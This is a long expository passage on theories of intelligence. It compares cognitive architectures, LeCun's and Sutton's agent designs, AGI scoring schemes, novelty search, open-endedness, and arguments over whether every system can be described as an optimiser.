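ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has a similar cycle but a different purpose. Its designers mainly want to reproduce human behaviour, including its delays and mistakes, whereas Soar's designers mainly want to build capable agents. Only one rule acts in each ACT-R cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in models of people. Soar's working memory has no size limit, but ACT-R's consists of a few *buffers* that each hold a single item, such as the current goal or a fact just recalled. To simulate several moves before acting, an ACT-R agent would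 have to keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and recalling them.

Recall takes time, and ACT-R predicts how much. Leaving aside noise and context, a fact's *activation* is

A = ln(Σ t^(−0.5)),

where the sum covers every past use of the fact and t is the number of seconds since that use. Recall time is proportional to e^(−A). A fact that someone used once, 4 seconds ago, contributes 0.5 to the sum, while one used once, 100 seconds ago, contributes 0.1 and takes five times as long to recall. Five uses about 100 seconds ago would make up the difference. An experimenter can check predictions like these with a stopwatch, and no statement of what the person is trying to achieve would supply them.

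### The Common Model and the brain

*A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), by Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom, summarised what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, have in common. Their proposal, now called the *Common Model of Cognition*, has five components: perception, action, working memory, a long-term memory for facts, and a procedural memory for skills. The components run at the same time and communicate mostly through working memory. Language and planning have no components of their own, because the model treats them as long sequences of simple cycles.

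Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned whether the evidence of convergence was good enough. Architectures that share designers and ideas may well agree without being right. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) added that the comparison with the standard model of physics fails because the Common Model has no symmetry laws from which to derive predictions.

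Brain imaging offers more independent evidence. Stocco, Sibert and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, used scans of 200 people doing seven tasks. They matched each component to a brain region, such as the prefrontal cortex for working memory and the basal ganglia for procedural memory, and asked which pattern of connections best explained the activity. The method assumes that

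dy/dt = Ay + Cx,

where y is the activity of the five regions, x represents events in the task, and C gives the direct effect of those events. The matrix A contains the strengths of the connections between regions, and each theory allows some connections and rules out others.

In three of the Common Model's six rivals, all activity passes through one central region, and in the other three it moves in a fixed order from perception to action. The Common Model fitted the data far better than any rival, on each task and overall. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, found that it also did best for people lying in a scanner with no task.

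This is less conclusive than it sounds. All seven models had the same five components, so the study tested how the parts are connected, not whether these are the right parts. Five components allow 20 one-way connections, so the study compared only seven of over a million possible patterns. One of the rivals was also very similar to the Common Model, which Sibert and colleagues describe as roughly a hub centred on working memory with a direct link between perception and action.

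To avoid relying on a small number of rival models, Hake, Sibert and Stocco inferred the connections from the same scans in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*. They tested whether activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. The result agreed with the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible connections, including each region's connection to itself. It also included direct links from perception and action to long-term memory, which would let people store experiences without first passing them through working memory. However, the connections varied considerably between tasks, which fits poorly with a theory of a fixed architecture.

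### LeCun's six modules

In 2022 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture whose parts would learn most of what they know. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules:

- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world.
- The *world model* predicts what would happen next, given an action.
- The *cost* module gives a state a number for how uncomfortable it is. Part of this, the *intrinsic cost*, is fixed and covers things like damage. The other part, the *critic*, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
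- The *actor* proposes sequences of actions.
- *Short-term memory* keeps track of states and their costs.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted total cost, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state. Engineers have long controlled machines this way. LeCun adds a method for learning the world model. People can predict that a dropped bottle of water will fall and splash, but not where every droplet will go, so a system trained to predict each pixel of a video produces a blur. LeCun's system learns an abstract description of each scene that omits unpredictable details, and predicts the next description. Descriptions at several levels of abstraction would allow longer plans. For example, a high-level plan for making crêpes could be "mix the batter, then fry it", with the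 cook's exact hand movements left to a lower level.

A partial version, V-JEPA 2, exists. According to results quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, it learned from video and then from under 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and put them in place, without training on data from either one.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to pursue this approach at a new company, AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he grants that language models write good code and will become more useful, but denies that they will lead to human-level intelligence. In an April lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost no AI agents can predict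 the outcomes of their actions. He expects that, at best, researchers will be confident within five years that they are on a good path.

That criticism of agents is hard to reconcile with the results on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra worked out what each control did and planned its moves accordingly. Richens and colleagues' theorem also implies that an agent that reliably reaches goals that take many steps has learned a good deal about the effects of its actions. LeCun's case is stronger for the physical world. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his observation that there are still no domestic robots, and that no machine can do what a house cat does.

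### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposes a related division of the human brain in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. In Byrnes's account, it starts with no useful knowledge and learns everything from experience. Genes largely specify the circuits of the *steering subsystem*, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. This subsystem produces hunger, pain and other innate reactions, and these determine what a person learns to want.

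Genes can't specify in advance how the steering subsystem should react to learned ideas such as "freezer". Byrnes suggests that other circuits learn to predict the subsystem's reactions. When a child eats ice cream, the steering subsystem reacts to the sugar. The predicting circuits learn which thoughts tend to come before that reaction, and soon the thought of opening the freezer is attractive in itself.

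The claim that the cortex starts without useful knowledge is controversial, partly because newborns already prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces. Byrnes can answer that the brainstem has simple visual circuits of its own, which direct a baby's attention to faces so that the cortex can learn about them.

The steering subsystem corresponds roughly to LeCun's intrinsic cost, and the circuits that predict it to his critic. LeCun's architecture has a place for an intrinsic cost, but Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun had not explained what intrinsic cost would make a machine care about people.

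### Architectures around language models

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, and stores nothing between conversations. Developers turn it into an agent by adding other parts. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser. The model chooses a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model chooses again. The model can also write notes to files and read them later.

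*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes these parts in the older vocabulary. The text in the model's context window is working memory, the stored notes are long-term memory, the model's weights and the program's code are procedural memory, and the loop is a decision cycle. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) compares the mechanisms in more detail. Unlike a plain language model, Soar has a built-in signal of what kind of knowledge is missing, because each impasse has a type.

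Some researchers combine cognitive architectures with language models. In *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products, a Soar agent queries a language model whenever it reaches an impasse. Chunking turns the response into a permanent rule, so the agent doesn't need to query the model again at the same impasse, although a bad response would presumably become permanent too.

The added parts can make a large difference, as OpenAI's memory features did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This supports the idea that an arrangement of parts matters, though the arrangement was much simpler than Soar's.

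### General intelligence as a profile of abilities

Architectures describe parts, but a test can only measure what the parts can do together. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from the way people's scores on many mental tests vary together. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points:

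| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are well out of date, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) was still using them in November 2026.

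*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when the list is fixed in advance, a developer can't pass by choosing the abilities at which a system happens to excel. It also notes that the definition leaves out independent action and doesn't specify whether good answers to prompts are enough.

The total is harder to defend than the list. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories. Its speed adds 9 points to the total, but a system that cannot retain new information is probably not generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to letting strengths offset weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of 0 because one of its scores is 0. That seems too harsh for a system with full marks in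 mathematics, so the choice of average matters as much as the measurements.

The choice of abilities and weights also affects the score. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical and sensory abilities that the original theory includes, among them touch and motor skill. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. Under that weighting, a system with perfect scores in the other four areas but zero in sensing and movement would get only 50%.

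It is also unclear what counts as the system. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories applies to the model on its own, whereas an agent with files can keep notes for months. Reynolds regards such additions as a way to fake lasting memory. A general memory feature that any customer can use would count as part of the system by the standard Chollet applied to ARC-AGI-3.

### Parts and purposes

An architecture explains how a system produces its behaviour, while an objective explains what the behaviour is for. A complete account of a heart describes its valves and its function of pumping blood, and an account of a mind could also include both kinds of explanation.

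The leading architectures contain objectives. *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a forum discussion, calls LeCun's agent "an optimizer by design". Soar and ACT-R both use rewards to learn which operators or rules are worth choosing, by a version of a method that Sutton published in 1988. Laird acknowledges a gap in this approach, because rules often supply the reward and an unfamiliar task may need new rules. Russell and Subramanian's formula for bounded optimality also combines optimisation with architecture, but starts from optimisation. It specifies the best program for a machine M, and an architecture can be seen as part of the description of M.

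So the architecture view doesn't contradict the definition claim. It is a stronger challenge to the explanation claim. Suppose two Soar agents have the same goal in the jug puzzle, but only one has learned the rule for filling the small jug. From the goal, we can predict that both will probably succeed, but not that only the agent without the rule will stop to think, or that this agent will be quicker next time. And if the parts of a mind have different objectives, the whole may not have a single objective ("Theories now under construction").

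### The bitter lesson

Supporters of "Reward is enough" can accept all this and still think that nobody should design the parts, because a learner will develop whatever memory and planning it needs. Sutton gave the best-known argument for this in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, general methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper. His examples include chess, where deep search beat programs built on human understanding of the game, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He concluded that minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that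 complexity.

Results since then have mostly supported him. Language models that learned from enormous amounts of data can now do research mathematics, and no system built from hand-written rules has come close. The lesson may apply to Newell's own project too. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in 2025, presents a language model trained further on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments as a step towards a unified theory. The model predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in almost every case. But it doesn't identify the parts of a mind, so explaining those choices will take further work.

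In defence of cognitive architectures, Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird (2022) argued that the successful AI systems of the time each needed massive training for one narrow task and only gave the impression of a mind at work. The best models of 2026 still need massive training, but they are not confined to one task.

A better reply is that an architecture isn't the kind of knowledge Sutton warned about. Soar's decision cycle contains nothing about jugs or chess, and chunking is a general learning method. However, Sutton also requires that a method make good use of more computation. A faster computer would let a Soar agent search further ahead, but the agent would still depend on its programmers for much of its initial knowledge. A larger neural network, by contrast, can learn more from the same data.

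Explicit rules do have the advantage that people can inspect them. The Soar project's publications include a 2026 method for translating Soar models into the language of PRISM, a program that can calculate how likely a system is to reach an unsafe state. No comparable method exists for large language models.

Brooks, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), replied that the winning methods contain plenty of human design. For instance, convolutional networks recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because their designers built that ability in instead of leaving the network to learn it for each position. The added memory that helped Astra is also human design, though Sutton might expect training to replace it in time.

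Sutton has since proposed his own architecture in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022). His agent has four parts: perception, a policy for choosing actions, a value function that predicts future reward, and a model of the world. LeCun's perception, actor, critic and world-model modules do much the same jobs. Sutton and LeCun disagree, however, about where the objective belongs. Sutton's agent receives its reward from outside, while LeCun's computes its basic costs in a module that designers fix in advance.

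## Search without an objective

Sutton's and LeCun's agents each have a fixed objective while they learn. Some researchers regard this as an obstacle. They argue that the most capable systems come from processes that pursue no particular goal and keep whatever is new and interesting, because nobody can predict what will be useful. For example, engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephones, and others later used them to build the first electronic computers. A sponsor who funded only inventions that resembled a computer would have had no reason to fund vacuum tubes. Natural selection also produced human brains without aiming at them.

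### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, turned this idea into an algorithm called *novelty search*. They evolved small neural networks that each steered a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method scores each network by how close its robot finishes to the exit, and lets the best scorers reproduce with random changes. Novelty search works as follows:

1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record the point x where it finishes.
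2. Find the k points nearest to x among the finishing points of the current population and an archive of earlier ones.
3. Calculate the novelty of x, which is the average distance to those points: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).
4. If the novelty is above a threshold, add x to the archive.
5. Let the networks with the highest novelty reproduce, and repeat.

Suppose k is 3. A robot that finishes in a crowded corner, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours, scores 2. A robot that finishes in an empty corridor, at distances of 10, 12 and 14, scores 12, even if it is further from the exit. Once several robots have reached the corridor, finishing there scores low, and the search favours robots that finish elsewhere. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it can stop the search.

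In 39 of 40 runs on the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a network that reached the exit. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 runs, and choosing parents at random succeeded in 4.

Closeness to the exit was such a poor guide because the correct route first leads away from it, while several dead ends lead towards it. Suppose one robot is stuck in a dead end 20 units from the exit, and another has started along the correct route but is still 60 units away. The first robot scores higher, so its descendants fill the dead end. Any that back out score worse and die out. Novelty search also sends robots into the dead end, but it stops rewarding them for going there once that is no longer new.

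*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* generalises from such results, arguing that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its gradient helps a search reach it. Mazes are weak evidence for such a broad claim, because Lehman and Stanley designed the harder one to mislead. They also tested novelty search on teaching a two-legged robot to walk, a task that nobody had designed to mislead. Robots controlled by networks from novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots whose networks were rewarded for distance. A robot that begins to swing its legs usually falls, so a reward for distance tends to eliminate the movements that walking requires.

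A defender of the optimisation view can reply that novelty is itself an objective. Lehman and Stanley say that the algorithm explicitly maximises novelty, and it ranks candidates by a score, so it is an optimiser. But the score depends on what the search has already found, so the same finishing point can score highest in one generation and very low a few generations later. The learning progress that drives a curious robot changes in a similar way. The experiment shows that the best way to achieve a goal is sometimes to optimise something else. It doesn't count against the definition claim, because Lehman and Stanley still judged success by whether a robot reached the exit.

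### Evolved and trained networks

How a search proceeds may also affect what it builds. Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the colour of every pixel from its position. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked, and the site produced altered copies of the networks behind them. Starting from abstract shapes, visitors bred skulls, butterflies and cars, mostly without planning to.

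In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took the network that drew a skull and used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to copy the picture. The two skulls look identical. Each neuron's activity varies from pixel to pixel, so the researchers could display every neuron as a picture and compare the two networks internally.

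In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and lasted to the end, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The neurons of the trained network showed an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull matched only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the whole picture.

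Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation *unified* and *factored* because it stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network *fractured* and *entangled*, and compare it to a program full of copied and pasted code. They attribute the difference to the order in which features were discovered. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so later features could build on the symmetry. Gradient descent instead optimised the trained network to match the finished picture from the start.

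Other explanations are possible. The evolutionary method starts with small networks and adds parts, which may keep them tidy, and people tend to choose symmetrical pictures. The comparison also favours the evolved network, because the target was a picture its own structure had produced. But Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary method, given Picbreeder pictures as targets, produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests having a target was part of the cause.

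It is unclear how far the result extends. Each network draws only one picture, and the detailed comparisons cover three pictures. For language models, the evidence is inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had a separate procedure for each. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but that could be because it had a single procedure or just because it had more examples of each kind.

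Tidy organisation can help a network keep what it has learned when it is retrained. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained both kinds of network on one part of a picture, for instance to open the skull's mouth and close it again. After 30 cycles, the evolved network still drew the rest of the skull well, while the trained network's skull was visibly degraded. But both networks damaged the rest of the picture when they were retrained to add an X to one side of the skull, so the evolved network's advantage was limited to changes that suited its structure.

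Open-ended search may not be the only way to get this kind of organisation. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one network to compress and reconstruct the internal activity of another. Training penalises the network being reconstructed when the reconstruction is poor, which encourages regular patterns. The method made the internal patterns of a network trained to draw a butterfly much more regular. It also helped a network learn division in clock arithmetic with 97 hours. That network needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve problems it hadn't seen, though this doesn't count the work of training the additional network. The study, which Lehman and Stanley co-authored, weakens the strongest reading of their earlier work, because if regularity is what matters, a designer can make it part of the objective.

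### Self-copying programs

Picbreeder had no fixed target, but people still decided what to keep. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) removed that choice too. Each run begins with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. Every string is a program in a very simple language, in which ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, such as "move this pointer" or "copy a byte from here to there". In each round, or *epoch*, the computer pairs the strings at random, joins each pair into a single program, runs it, and splits it again. A program can overwrite itself or its partner, and nothing scores the programs.

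If a program happens to overwrite its partner with a copy of itself, there are then two copies, and each can do the same to another partner. If every encounter succeeded, 17 doublings would fill the population. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in about 40% of 1,000 runs. They took over about as often without random mutation, so the researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

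No self-copiers appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write in it by hand was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads this research at Google, gives the experiment a large role in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* He presents life as computation that reproduces itself, and argues that life becomes more complex when simpler replicators merge. In this account, the same process gives rise to intelligence, which is an ability to predict and influence the future.

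A follow-up that Agüera y Arcas co-wrote revises part of the picture. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that detects a single self-copier before it has spread. They counted how many programs they had to test, on average, to find the first one:

| Source of programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs running on one another | 5 million |
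| Random strings, about half the bytes instructions | 0.45 million |

Interaction between programs was a better search method than blind sampling, but sampling with a more suitable mix of bytes was about ten times better than interaction. A self-copier needs interaction to spread but can appear without it. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could combine pieces that earlier copying had put together, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that merging explains how replicators begin, although the researchers still think biology makes powerful use of recombination.

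The experiment also shows more about reproduction than about intelligence, since none of these programs learned or planned anything. Once copying begins, programs that are more reliable at copying themselves become more common, which is a simple form of natural selection. Whether this counts as having an objective depends on how freely one may attribute objectives to things (see "Whether every system can be described as an optimiser").

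### A definition of open-endedness

Most artificial worlds of this kind eventually stop producing anything new. Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it keeps making interesting discoveries. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made this idea precise by adding an observer, who sees the products of a system one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both:

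- *Novel.* For every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Someone who stopped learning now would always meet something harder to predict later on.
- *Learnable.* Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the products makes each later one easier to predict.

Suppose an engineering student studies a series of aircraft designs. After seeing 10 designs, the student predicts the 30th with an error of 0.4 and the 40th with an error of 0.6. The series is novel because later designs are more surprising. After 20 designs, the errors fall to 0.3 and 0.5, so the series is also learnable. Television static isn't novel in this sense, because once an observer knows its statistics, no picture is harder to predict than another. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help an observer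 predict the next. Learnability also depends on the observer, since a mouse would learn nothing from the aircraft designs.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as open-ended for human players. As it trained, it kept finding strategies that experts didn't expect but could learn from. AlphaGo had a fixed objective, to win, but their definition allows this because it concerns what a system produces. A fixed objective can keep generating new problems if the opponent keeps improving.

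A model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended by this definition, because an observer could eventually learn everything in the dataset. Hughes and colleagues argued that superhuman intelligence needs open-endedness, since it must find solutions that no human has found. They accepted that recent progress had come mainly from training on internet-scale data, but expected this approach to level off soon. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, so nobody has properly tested that forecast.

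Systems from 2026 combine open-ended exploration with objectives. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which cites Hughes and colleagues' account of open-endedness, describes programs that use a language model to do a task and to rewrite their own code, including the code that does the rewriting. The system keeps earlier versions in an archive. It is more likely to choose a version for further changes if that version scores well, but less likely if it already has many working descendants, so a mediocre version with few descendants can still be chosen. Without this open-ended exploration, the programs made little or no progress. But the scores came from fixed benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated unlimited improvement. In one setting of *RSI-Env* (2026), agents choose their own direction of improvement, but their instructions still tell them to become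 more capable.

Some guidance of this kind seems necessary when there are too many ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could always find somewhere new to go in the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, though rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, succeeding in 2. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics could similarly end up pursuing obscure theorems. They suggest using language models to judge what people would find interesting. This may work, but the models learned much of what interests people by training on a fixed objective, predicting human text.

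### Capable systems with fixed objectives

The best language models are the main evidence against the claim that the most capable systems come from processes without a fixed goal. Developers train them to predict text and then to earn rewards, and no system built by novelty search alone can do anything comparable. Language models found the mathematical proofs of 2026 at the edges of human knowledge, where training data are scarce and where Kumar and colleagues expected fractured organisation to do the most harm. The models' internal organisation may still be fractured, but evidently not badly enough to prevent major discoveries.

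Supporters of open-ended search can answer that these models learned from human culture, which has no single objective, and that the methods behind them came from research with other aims. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, for translation. This is a reasonable account of how the field got here, but it replaces a claim about how to train a capable system with a claim about the history that made such training possible. Defenders of the embodied view can make a similar change to their claim by saying that only the first thinkers needed bodies.

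People also chose the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Choosing a worthwhile new problem is harder to reward, because its value may not be clear for decades. If systems trained on fixed objectives began to pose problems that reshaped a science, that would greatly weaken the case that open-ended search is necessary.

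## Whether every system can be described as an optimiser

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a robot that only twitches. It doesn't seem to have a goal, but it perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to every history of the world in which the robot always twitches and 0 to every other history. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object likewise perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. If this is all that "optimiser" means, every system is one, so calling a system an optimiser tells us nothing about it.

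McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, gave this objection a mathematical form. They proved that a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs can always find a goal and a set of beliefs that make those responses optimal. If the system never acts at random, the theorist can choose a goal and beliefs for which no other behaviour would be optimal. For instance, the theorist can say the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it is an obstacle to identifying agents from their behaviour alone.

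### What is left of the money-pump argument

According to the money-pump argument, an agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function can lose money and get nothing in return. But if every behaviour fits some utility function, the argument rules out no behaviour. Ann, who paid three cents to get back the apple she started with, may prefer days on which she makes that round of trades. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot either, since it never accepts a trade.

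Defenders reply by restricting what preferences may be about. If Ann's utility can depend only on the fruit and money she has at the end of the day, she has made a mistake, because she could have kept both the apple and the three cents. The argument then does rule something out, but the restriction is an extra assumption about what the agent cares about, and the argument gives no reason to accept it. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, concludes that no argument of this kind shows that even a superintelligent system must have goals. Shah still thinks such a system would probably have goals by default, for reasons of economic efficiency. That is a prediction about what people will build, which needs different evidence ("Whether more capable AI systems behave more like optimisers").

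Restricting objectives to functions of the final state can also exclude too much. Someone who wants to win at chess without cheating cares how they win, and no function of the final position can represent that. A useful restriction has to allow objectives that depend on some facts about the past, while excluding the objective that everything happen exactly as it did. Requiring the objective to be simple isn't enough, because "always twitch" is very simple. The problem with that objective is that attributing it to a robot doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from knowing that the robot always twitches.

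### The free-energy principle

The free-energy principle, which describes lasting systems as keeping their observations unsurprising, faces a similar objection. Its proponents partly accept it. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, explain that any system that stays within its characteristic states can be described as if it were inferring the causes of its observations and bringing about the states typical of its kind. They call this description "somewhat tautological".

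*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. A physicist can use least action to simulate a particular throw of a ball, but not to learn how to throw one. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) rejects the comparison because the principle of least action makes a claim that observations could refute. It treats Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws, as a closer parallel. For example, if the laws governing a system don't change over time, the system conserves energy. The theorem only connects one piece of mathematics with another, and on this account the free energy principle does the same.

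A near-tautology can still help people build things. Friston and colleagues specify which states an agent prefers, have a program learn a model of its surroundings, and see how well it plays a small arcade game, a test it could have failed. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) makes the same distinction between the principle, which no experiment can refute, and specific models of how a brain might follow it, and notes that different applications assume different models, approximations and neural mechanisms. A supporter whose model fails can therefore replace the model and keep the principle.

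The mathematics of the free energy principle may also cover fewer systems than the broad statement suggests. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) examined some of the simplest systems to which the principle could apply. It found that two of the principle's requirements, including a statistical boundary between a system's inside and outside, hold only in a narrow range of cases.

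### Flint's definition

Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, defines optimisation by what a physical system does, without mentioning preferences. Under this definition, a system is optimising if it tends to move from a large set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and still does so when something disturbs it. The system is the whole arrangement, such as a thermostat together with its heater and the room.

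| System | Starting states | Target states | Recovers from | Doesn't recover from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Ball anywhere in the bowl | Ball at the bottom | A push | A barrier on the slope |
| Thermostat, heater and room | A wide range of temperatures | Temperatures near the setting | Someone briefly opening a window | Someone replacing the heater with a cooler |
| Tree in fertile ground | A seed, or a tree of any size | A fully grown tree | Loss of leaves, branches or even the trunk | Damage to the DNA in all its cells |

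All three systems qualify, but many others don't, so calling a system an optimiser under this definition is a claim that could be false. If someone moves one of several billiard balls while they are rolling, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite nudged into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in but doesn't bring back any that has escaped. The twitching robot fails too, because if someone carries it across the room, it just twitches there.

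Flint counts a ball in a bowl as an optimising system. This may seem too generous, but he holds that optimisation comes in degrees. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the ball will get there despite barriers as well as pushes. Systems also differ in how easily someone can change their target. Turning a dial changes a thermostat's target, but changing a tree's would require new DNA in all its cells, and no tiny change will make the ball settle somewhere else.

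Flint's definition resembles what mathematicians call an *attractor*, and an attractor need not be intelligent. By this definition, the random programs in *Computational Life* formed a weak optimising system, since many different starting populations ended up full of self-copiers. Whether a system qualifies also depends on which states the observer tracks. On a frictionless table with pockets, every ball eventually falls in, so billiards qualifies if the target is "all balls in pockets". Most importantly for a theory of intelligence, the definition leaves out learning. An animal can reach food in many kinds of surroundings without knowing in advance which kind it is in, whereas a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl depends on the bowl being there.

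### The intentional stance

We can predict a system from the laws of physics and what it is made of, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the *physical stance*. We can also assume that it has beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them, which he calls taking the *intentional stance*. Yudkowsky takes the intentional stance when he forecasts that Deep Blue will win. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) defends this stance as a strategy that works. On his view, we are entitled to treat a system as having goals to the extent that the strategy is useful for predicting it.

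This seems to make goals depend on the observer's ignorance. Martians who could calculate every human movement from physics would never need to assume that people want anything. *The intentional stance* argues that the Martians would still miss patterns in human behaviour that are "perfectly objective" but visible only from this stance. For example, people who want to catch the same train may run, cycle or take a taxi. These are very different physical events, but the shared goal explains why they all end at the station.

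*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* uses this idea to explain when talk of goals is worthwhile. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so adding that it "wants" the room to be warm explains nothing more. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The goal of finding food links these cases, while no single chemical explanation covers exactly these cases.

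Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the comparison mathematical. A "device" description lists which output follows which input, and an "agent" description gives a goal and leaves a planner to work out the outputs. With even odds at the start, the probability that a system is an agent is

M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent and device descriptions give to the observed behaviour. One version weights descriptions by length, as AIXI weights programs, so a goal that takes 10 bits to state beats an equally accurate 20-bit list of responses by about 1,000 to 1.

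The comparison gives sensible results for several examples. Newton's laws explain why a stone falls along a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally easy to state. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well even without search, and "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than the huge list of apparently arbitrary weights needed to describe it as a device.

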